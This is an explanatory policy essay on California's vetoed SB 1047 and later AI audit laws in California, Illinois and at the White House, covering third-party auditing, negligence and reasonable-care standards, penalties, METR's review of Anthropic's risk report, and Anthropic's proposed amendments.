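In October 2024, about two weeks after the veto, the second version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to commissioning a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures. The review would have been narrower than SB 1047's audit because it did not cover whether those procedures amounted to reasonable care.

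### Auditors and pre-harm enforcement

That difference caused one of Anthropic's remaining worries about the bill. The company had asked the legislature to limit pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer for breaking a rule before any harm has occurred. The August amendments largely did so, but in its letter to Newsom that month, Anthropic warned that the audit rules preserved "some concerning aspects" of pre-harm enforcement.

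The concern was that audits could make it hard for developers to reject voluntary guidance. The Government Operations Agency would issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, and developers had to consider it but could choose not to follow it. The agency would also write binding rules for auditors, who had to measure compliance with the whole section, including the duty to take reasonable care. If those rules required auditors to judge reasonable care by the guidance, a developer that departed from it could receive a bad report even if its models had harmed nobody.

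Anthropic's "best understanding" was that the provisions would not cause unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but it found the language ambiguous enough to be concerning. It thought the provisions could produce clear standards and a well-functioning system of audits if implemented well, but could draw auditors' attention away from the most important safety questions if implemented badly. Its letter also listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable, so Anthropic was not objecting to audits as such.

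The final text supports Anthropic's more optimistic reading. An auditor could criticise a developer but could not fine it or stop a release. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the developer had broken the law, and the auditor's opinion would not have settled the question. The largest penalties would also have required harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction before any harm occurred, based on a bad audit report. Anthropic raised that power as a separate concern. Audits would have made the power easier to use by supplying evidence, which was arguably much of their purpose.

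### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, about two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed two California laws about AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them. An organisation may charge the companies it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

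One early draft gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harms caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later draft instead presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law provides only that an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for audits, but an injured person does not have to overcome a private certificate before a court will consider the claim.

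The companion law, AB 1405, covers compliance audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises its main provisions. The agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must avoid financial and other interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred an auditor from working for the company for 12 months after the audit.

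The two laws distinguish risk assessment from compliance more clearly than one draft of SB 813 did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* shows that this draft used the term "covered audit" for both a check against state law and an assessment against an advanced safety standard.

Auditor independence is already a practical problem. After the breach of Hugging Face in 2026, METR investigated OpenAI's part in the incident. The investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This does not show that METR's findings were biased, but a non-profit would find it difficult to pay for an investigation on that scale, and a rule about market-rate fees does not obviously cover free credits.

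SB 1047 would have created demand for auditors a year before the state wrote the detailed rules. California is now doing the reverse. This may be sensible because it gives the state time to find out who is competent. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". But auditors have little reason to enter the field if nobody has to hire them.

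### Compulsory audits return

Illinois has since adopted the audit requirement that Newsom vetoed. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three states' laws otherwise very similar.

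According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. SB 1047's would have begun two years earlier. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 1047's maximum penalties were at least ten times as large, but they would have applied only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

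Officials in California now want to go further than SB 1047 did. In a September executive order, Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The independent testing that the agency recommended in November would be compulsory and, according to the governor's summary, would continue throughout a model's training, development and deployment. That would combine the two kinds of outside check, since SB 1047's auditor would have checked only compliance. The state would also set baseline standards, so auditors would no longer measure a company mainly against its own plan.

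Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (7 December 2026) reports on the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later documents list SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the standards the companies accepted included independent audits.

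The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

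SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to hire auditors in 2026. Unlike the developers' own safety frameworks, the bill would have legally required them to see the audit through and to publish the report even if it was unfavorable.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows what an outsider with good access can discover. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and in August the company published a Risk Report on how close it was to that threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading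 indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report gave readers little basis for the second conclusion. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

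METR was assessing Anthropic's judgement of its own risks, whereas an audit under SB 1047 would have checked compliance. The two can overlap. If a protocol under the bill had required stronger precautions once a model crossed a threshold, an auditor checking compliance would have had to ask whether the model had crossed it.

The terms of METR's access allowed it to publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

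Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review of another part of its Risk Report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An auditor under SB 1047 would have been in a stronger position than METR, because the developer could not have vetoed the report and the Attorney General could have read all of it. The public might not have seen much more than it did in METR's case, though, because the bill allowed developers to redact trade secrets, and information that would help competitors is often a trade secret.

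## Reasonable care: the framework as evidence in court

Under SB 1047, an auditor could have exposed a developer's failures, but only a court could have held the developer liable for them. The court would often have had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, which is the central question in negligence law. Section 22606(b) would have made the developer's safety and security protocol part of the evidence.

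### How negligence works

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been, the breach caused harm, and the harm amounted to real damage. Suppose a shopkeeper mops a floor without a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The shopkeeper owed customers a duty of care and probably breached it, and the broken wrist is the damage. But if the customer was looking at a phone and would have missed a sign anyway, the missing sign did not cause the fall, and the claim may fail.

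California's duty of reasonable care is broad. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites a section of the Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves.

Breach is harder to judge, especially for a new technology. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for it, under which a person should take a precaution if

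B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of that loss without the precaution. If a precaution only makes the loss less likely, P is the reduction in probability. For example, a safeguard that costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by two percentage points saves $10 million on average, so a reasonable developer would adopt it. If it lowers the chance by only half a point, it saves $2.5 million and the developer could reasonably do without it.

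Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely for a new AI model, so a court would have to rely on other evidence, such as what the developer knew, what it had planned to do and what its competitors did.

### From excluding risk to taking care

Before SB 1047 adopted reasonable care, its February version set two other standards. To escape most of the duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. A developer that could not do so needed a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that it would not produce a model with such a capability or that its safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harms.

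On 5 June, the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude" with "reasonable assurance" and added that the new phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It also relaxed the requirement for safeguards from preventing critical harms to preventing an *unreasonable risk* of them. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout.

The three standards would have treated the same evidence differently. Suppose a developer's tests find no sign that a model can help design a pathogen, but specialists know that such tests sometimes miss abilities:

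- To "reasonably exclude" the ability, the developer would have needed grounds for ruling it out. Clean results from unreliable tests might not have been enough, in which case the developer would have had to meet the full set of duties.
- For "reasonable assurance", the developer would have needed substantial confidence in the outcome. Financial auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence.
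- For "reasonable care", the developer would have had to test and protect the model as a careful developer would. If it did, it could meet the standard while remaining unsure about the result.

The last change therefore moved the court's attention from how safe the model was to how the developer had behaved, but not completely, because the bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines that as a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which clarifies little.

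In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee worried that the bill might be hard to interpret because so many of its definitions and standards used the word "reasonable". Calvin explained the final wording in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The sponsors preferred the most common standard in existing liability law because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

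Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that a misreading of the bill probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from it. Opponents had said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could be catastrophic, although the text explicitly required less than certainty. Brookings expected the switch to "reasonable care" to make developers' safety work less rigorous but the law more predictable, since courts have applied that standard for centuries.

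### The four factors

In August the California Legislature also listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its protocol;
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
3. whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior", in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
4. the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

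All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer in court but not guaranteed a win. That summer, Anthropic had proposed that courts consider a protocol's quality.

An earlier version of the bill compared developers more strictly. As the Senate Judiciary Committee explained, a developer could not rely on a safety determination that ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, and a risk was foreseeable if even one other developer of a comparable model had already identified it. The final version let a court consider the whole range of competitors' practices, including poor ones.

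Comparing protocols would have been difficult even with the documents side by side. Google DeepMind's testing interval was a sixfold increase in effective compute and OpenAI's was a twofold increase, so a lawyer could have argued that Google DeepMind's was worse. Google DeepMind could have answered that the right interval depends on how early its warning tests trigger, and that frequent testing matters less if they trigger early. A jury would probably have needed expert witnesses to choose between these arguments.

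It would also have been hard to compare how well companies implemented their protocols, because a developer's own files would have revealed much more than anything it could obtain about its rivals. The bill did not define who counted as a peer, so "developers of comparably powerful models" could have included foreign companies with no protocol.

If a developer had promised more in its voluntary framework than in its legal protocol, the Attorney General could have argued in such a case that the company knew of a better precaution and considered it practical. A rival's framework could also have been evidence of what other developers were willing to do. A developer that published a demanding framework would therefore have raised the standard for its competitors, but it would also have given the Attorney General a list of promises to check its conduct against.

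Even without SB 1047, a court could treat an AI developer's framework much as it treats an employer's own safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that jurors could consider such rules as evidence of what due care required. The rules did not settle the question, because an employer may ask more of its staff than the law does.

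### A strong plan ignored and a weak plan followed

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each have a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train. Criminals use each model in an attack on an electricity network. The two attacks are identical, and each injures dozens of people and does $600 million of damage.

Alder's protocol was among the best in the industry. It required outside experts to spend four weeks trying to misuse the model with its safeguards on. When a rival announced a launch date, Alder stopped the tests after one week and released the model. Birch's protocol required only an automated test and a simple filter on users' requests, and Birch carried out both exactly as written. Most developers of similar models used expert testers.

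| Consideration | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | Strong | Weak |
| Faithfulness to it | Poor | Excellent |
| Comparison with peers | Superior on paper, inferior in practice | Inferior on paper, faithful in practice |
| Investigation and management of risks | Cut short | Thin throughout |

Alder would have been easier to sue. The bill required developers to implement their protocols as written, so the Attorney General could have proved a violation with Alder's own document and testing records, without having to show what a reasonable developer would have done. Alder's best defence would have been that the shortened tests did not cause the damage, which would be true if the attackers used a method that the experts would have missed in four weeks as well as in one.

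Although Birch could have shown that it kept every promise in its protocol, the Attorney General would have argued that the protocol had never provided the reasonable care the bill required. This would have been harder to prove, with experts disagreeing about how much testing was enough. If the court agreed that a careful developer would have used expert testers, and that those testers would have found the weakness, Birch would have lost.

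Alder might also have owed punitive damages, which the bill allowed under the state's usual rule. That rule requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. An email from an Alder executive ordering the testers to stop, despite their warnings, would come much closer to conscious disregard than Birch's poor judgement.

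Before the attack, however, Birch would have been easier to catch, because its weak plan would have been public and the Attorney General could have challenged it as soon as training began. Alder's plan would have looked excellent until an auditor or employee revealed that the company was not following it.

### Penalties and injunctions

The bill's largest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the harm did not have to be a critical harm. Under the enrolled text, a violation that led to one injury could have been enough, although Mowshowitz tied fines to critical harms in his guide to the bill.

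At the bill's maximum rates of 10 and 30 percent of the cost of computing, the penalties would have added up as follows:

| Cost of computing | First violation | Each later violation | One first and three later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $1 billion |

Four violations could thus have cost a developer as much as the original training. The bill capped the total penalty for related violations by auditors and operators of computing clusters, but not by developers. It also did not specify whether several failures behind one incident counted as separate violations, which could have changed the penalty severalfold.

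The bill based the maximum penalty on the cost of computing, using average cloud prices at the time of training. A company with its own cheap chips would not have faced a lower maximum, and later falls in computing prices would not have reduced it. Earlier versions counted all non-labour development costs. For a developer that spent $1 billion on computing and $300 million on data and other non-labour costs, the change would have lowered the maximum for a first violation from $130 million to $100 million.

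Developers would have owed damages in addition to the penalties. If a model that cost $100 million to train caused $500 million in harm, the damages could have been fifty times the maximum first penalty. The bill would have voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that passed this liability to customers.

In August the legislature reversed the rules on what the Attorney General could do before any harm occurred. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the June version, which let the Attorney General seek penalties without harm or an imminent threat but required one or the other for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). Under the final text, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a harmless violation, but such a violation could no longer cost the developer of a $1 billion model $100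 million.

The Attorney General could now seek penalties, roughly speaking, only after a critical harm had occurred or become imminent, but this limit did not apply to injunctions. A reader who asked under the *Guide to SB 1047* whether a company could still be sued for having no protocol was told that failing to publish one would violate the law and could lead to an injunction. Brookings reported the limit without this exception.

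It is less clear how easily the Attorney General could have won an injunction. Calvin described the bar as "high but reachable", because California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. But the bar is lower for public authorities. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably win its case, courts should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A developer might have rebutted this presumption by showing, for instance, that its missing paperwork endangered nobody and that a delayed release would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

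### What ordinary tort law already required

Supporters often said the bill's main duty was not new. The *Section-By-Section Summary* points out that everyone already has to take reasonable care or risk paying for foreseeable harm that results. Brookings concludes that the bill "largely clarifies" what this duty means for developers of the largest models. Mowshowitz thought that a negligent developer whose model caused a catastrophe would probably lose in court even without the bill.

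This is a good answer to the charge that SB 1047 imposed an extraordinary burden, but it raises the question of why California needed the bill. One reason is that the Attorney General could have sought an injunction before any damage occurred, whereas a person who sues for negligence normally has to wait until afterward. Mowshowitz considered transparency the main addition, since a court would have had a published plan and a documented risk assessment to judge the developer by.

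Existing law also leaves a gap when a criminal uses a company's product to hurt someone. The company can argue that the crime, not its own carelessness, caused the injury. This argument usually fails if the crime was foreseeable, but the victim has to prove that it was. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against criminal misuse of their models, so a developer could hardly have argued that such misuse was unforeseeable.

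Purely financial losses are another gap. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income through negligence claims, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A cyberattack that closed a port could leave thousands of companies with large losses and no claim. The bill authorised "monetary damages" without saying whether they included such losses.

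The bill preserved existing rights to sue, so victims could still have brought their own negligence cases, and it might have made those cases easier. California law presumes negligence when someone violates a statute and the violation causes the kind of injury the statute aims to prevent, provided the victim belongs to the group it protects. A victim of the attack on Alder's electricity network could have invoked this rule by proving that Alder broke its protocol. Legislators had planned to help such plaintiffs directly. In April, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the proposed Frontier Model Division was to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured individuals. Legislators dropped both the task and the division in August.

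For open-weight models, the effect depends on what juries would have decided without the bill. Brookings notes that someone can remove the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knows this can't easily claim it did not foresee the removal, under the bill or ordinary negligence law.

### An industry that stays weak together

The comparison with peers has a drawback. If every developer tests its models poorly, each can point to the others and call its own protocol "comparable". A company might even avoid improving its protocol if it thought this would raise the standard for the whole industry, including itself.

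Courts treat an industry's common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as its definition. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand's court still found the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

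SB 1047 took the same approach. The first factor was the quality of the developer's protocol, regardless of what other companies did, and no factor was conclusive. A better protocol would have given a developer better evidence in its defence, and so some reason to do more than other companies.

This reply is convincing as a statement of the law, but less so as a prediction of what would happen in court. A radio was cheap and already on sale in 1932, so a judge could easily see what the tug owners should have done. For an AI model, the best precaution may exist only at a rival company, or may not exist at all. In August 2024 there were only three detailed frameworks to compare, so a jury might have relied heavily on their average.

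### Writing less down

Liability can also discourage companies from writing honestly about danger. If an engineer writes that a safeguard does not work, that statement could become evidence in a later trial. Anthropic compared its first policy to building an aeroplane while flying it. The comparison was frank and useful to readers, but the company's lawyers might not have wanted a jury to hear it after an accident.

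SB 1047 would have limited a company's ability to stay silent about its safety practices, because it required detailed protocols and test records. Under the fourth factor, thin records would also have counted against the developer.

California's rules of evidence offer some protection too. If a company improves its precautions after an accident, a plaintiff generally cannot use the improvement to prove that the company had been negligent. A developer could therefore have strengthened its protocol after an attack without admitting fault. But the rule does not cover warnings written before the accident, and that is the kind of candour that liability discourages most. Developers would still have had reason to discuss their worst doubts aloud or through lawyers, and to word the required documents as cautiously as possible.

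### Harm beyond a company's means

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. For $150 million, it can add the safeguards that reasonable care requires and halve the risk. This saves society $500 million on average, so the safeguards are well worth buying. But without the safeguards, the company can lose at most $50 billion, and a 0.2 percent chance of that loss costs it only $100 million on average. If it cares only about money, it will skip the safeguards. A company able to pay the full $500 billion would face an average cost of $1 billion and would buy them.

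The bill's penalties would not have changed this result, since a bankrupt company cannot pay a fine either. But the bill did limit companies' ability to make themselves unable to pay. If affiliated companies had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, and this would have frustrated recovery, a court would have had to disregard the structure and hold them jointly liable. A large developer therefore could not have escaped liability simply by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money.

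Another solution is to make companies pay for near misses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, courts should award punitive damages that reflect the much larger disaster it could have caused. He also supports compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. SB 1047 included a modest version of the first idea by allowing penalties for violations that posed an imminent threat, even if nobody was hurt. But the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a $1 billion model was $100 million, however large the disaster might have been.

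In the worst cases, the developer might have been unable to pay for the harm, so the bill had to rely on the state acting beforehand. A court could have granted an injunction before the harm occurred, but the Attorney General would first have had to learn of the danger, most likely from the developer's safety protocol, an auditor or an employee.

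## Anthropic's case for leaving the contents to the developer

Anthropic wanted the state to have much less power to act before a disaster, and explained why in two letters in the summer of 2024. It wrote the first when SB 1047 still included a dedicated regulator and penalties for violations that had harmed nobody, and the second after the legislature had removed both. KQED described Anthropic as the first major generative AI developer to signal publicly that it was willing to work with Wiener on the bill.

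### The proposal of July 2024

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic listed. The company agreed with the bill's purpose. It expected AI systems to become capable of causing catastrophic harm soon and thought private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk.

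Anthropic called the bill's safety and security protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own responsible scaling policy and to the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Anthropic had applied its policy to two major product launches and considered such a policy a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

The dispute was therefore about who should decide what a protocol had to contain. In July, the bill required a protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, and the Attorney General could seek large penalties over an inadequate one before it had led to any harm. Anthropic proposed a different division of labour:

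- Every company developing models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not prescribe its contents.
- Before a catastrophe, the state could act if a company had failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol, if it had made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had been weaker than best practices or applicable standards and this weakness had played a significant part in the disaster. This would apply even if someone else had misused the model.

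The letter is slightly inconsistent about enforcement before harm. Anthropic's summary limits it to publication and honesty, while the detailed list of amendments adds failure to implement the protocol. If the detailed list is what Anthropic meant, the state could have enforced a company's promises but not challenged them as too weak. Alder, the hypothetical company that cut short its promised tests, could have been sued before the attack on the electricity network. Birch, which kept its inadequate promises, could not have been sued before the attack unless the danger was already imminent.

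Anthropic also explained why a developer should be liable for a crime that somebody else committed. It wrote that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent this. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures to prevent them. The argument is weaker for open-weight models because users can remove the training that makes them refuse, although the developer still chooses whether to publish the weights.

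Anthropic called its approach deterrence. It expected companies facing liability to use their specialist knowledge to find the best precautions, and to adapt faster than a regulator could. It also hoped to win over honest sceptics of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

### What Anthropic had learned from its own policy

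Anthropic's main evidence that the state should not set the contents was its own experience with its responsible scaling policy, which was less than a year old and the first of its kind. The company's leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting and refining the policy, but Anthropic still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

Anthropic thought a regulator could easily be wrong about which precautions worked. The proposed Frontier Model Division would have had a broad and vague mandate and no firsthand experience of developing frontier models, and the field had no established best practices. Anthropic thought companies needed room to experiment, and that best practices would emerge as they did.

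This is good evidence that a first draft will contain mistakes even when its drafters know the technology well. An agency that had never built a frontier model might well have made more. But Anthropic found the ambiguities only when it used the policy, and an outside reviewer might have found some of them earlier. For example, anyone who compared the main text with the appendix could have seen that the policy had two conflicting pass marks for its autonomy tests. The bill's requirement for wording that a third party could check was meant to address this kind of problem.

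Anthropic also told Wicks that its policy had been an effective way to manage risk. All of its models were then still at level 2, so it had not yet had to apply the policy to a model it considered capable of substantially raising the risk of catastrophe.

### What the legislature accepted

Wiener told KQED that he was not interested in a symbolic bill and "would not agree to amendments that would make it weak". After the Appropriations Committee amended the bill on 15 August, he said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic but not everything it proposed, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

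The table compares Anthropic's requests with the text the California Legislature passed at the end of August. A match does not prove that Anthropic caused the change, since others had asked for some of the same things. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) attributed the proposals to "Anthropic and others".

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Result |
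|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No division; the Government Operations Agency took over some of its work | Adopted |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four factors | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Published, with a copy to the Attorney General | Adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders can test a model before the pre-release assessment | Exception for "reasonable evaluation" | Adopted |
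| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Removed | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing and models | Removed | Adopted |
| Before harm, act only over missing, unimplemented or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties based on training costs only after harm or an imminent threat; injunctions for any violation | Partly adopted |
| Expect less precise and reproducible descriptions of tests | Not required before training; still required in the test records before release | Partly adopted |
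| Let the agency raise the computing threshold | Agency could raise or lower it | Partly adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million and a computing threshold | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of model weights with secure storage of a few copies | Neither remedy named | Partly adopted |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Narrower, but still included some contractors | Partly adopted |
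| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Nine required contents | Refused |
| Protect only whistleblowing about false statements or failure to follow the protocol | Also protected warnings about unreasonable risks | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove checks on cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept | Refused |
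| Exclude military and intelligence operations that serve US national security objectives | No such exclusion | Refused |

The legislature was more lenient about penalties than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that had no protocol or lied about the one it had, even if nobody had been harmed, and did not rule out fines. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction against such a company but not a penalty based on its training costs. However, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction for any violation, including ones that Anthropic wanted the state to act on only once a catastrophe had occurred or was imminent.

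The compromise on testing was mostly about timing. The July text required a protocol to identify specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and the final text let developers record those details after training had begun. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a point-by-point critique on the forum LessWrong, challenged Anthropic's objection to describing its tests so early, questioning whether a company could reliably carry out a testing procedure that it could not describe precisely without a lot of extra work.

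Anthropic had practical reasons for several of the requests that the legislature refused. It thought a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the staff dealing with them. Mowshowitz replied that 72 hours is the standard deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which are very similar. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, set the 15-day deadline that Anthropic had wanted.

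Anthropic also wanted to drop the checks on cloud customers because they duplicated federal requirements. Mowshowitz thought this unwise because the federal checks depended on President Biden's executive order, which he thought had about an even chance of disappearing within months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which would not have affected SB 1047's checks had the bill become law.

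### The letter to Newsom

On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. In July it had promised support only if the legislature made every change it had requested, and the legislature had refused several.

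Anthropic had become much less worried that the bill would hinder innovation, and it thought companies like itself could bear the cost of compliance. It expected the bill to encourage research as well as caution, because if courts were going to consider the quality of a company's safety protocol, companies would have a reason to invest in learning which precautions worked instead of spending everything on more powerful models.

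Apart from the rules for auditors, Anthropic's main remaining concerns were the incident deadline, the cloud checks, the whistleblower provisions and the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before harm, which it called "a vector for overreach". It thought these burdens would probably be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously. It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

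In the same letter, Anthropic said that AI was advancing so quickly that regulation was urgent, but that methods for making it safe were also changing quickly, so detailed rules could soon be out of date. It favoured laws that required companies to have a safety process without prescribing what was in it. It said more prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

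### Whether liability comes too late

Anthropic's plan relied on companies fearing the consequences they would face after a catastrophe. The LessWrong critique objected that the Attorney General would lose the power to challenge a grossly inadequate testing plan beforehand, and considered that power the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes. It also acknowledged that the state could use the same power to impose unjustified costs, and expressed uncertainty about whether the bill would do more good than harm overall.

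A commenter on the critique raised the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. A developer with $5 billion could not pay for a $400 billion catastrophe. The commenter thought the order of events was crucial, because developers would have a strong reason to become careful in time if several $1 billion disasters came months or years earlier, but not if the largest disaster came first. They also noted that nuclear power plants avoid this difficulty because their operators can be penalised for unsafe practices that never cause an accident.

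Deterrence also works badly on the sceptics whom Anthropic hoped to win over. Suppose a company with $5 billion to lose puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Its expected loss is $5,000, so it has almost no financial reason to take precautions. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the company has seriously underestimated a risk that falls mostly on other people.

Anthropic's plan let the state step in when a catastrophe was imminent, but officials would first have had to learn of the danger, and with no specialist regulator they would have depended heavily on company insiders. Anthropic wanted the bill to protect employees who reported false statements or a failure to follow the protocol. That version of the bill would not have protected an employee who told the Attorney General that the company was following its protocol but that the protocol was dangerously weak. Other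 whistleblower laws would still have applied, but they mainly protect people who report violations of the law, and a weak protocol would not have violated the law under Anthropic's plan.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called it "rather scary" to withhold serious fines until large harms had occurred. He accepted this as a compromise, partly because injunctions remained available.

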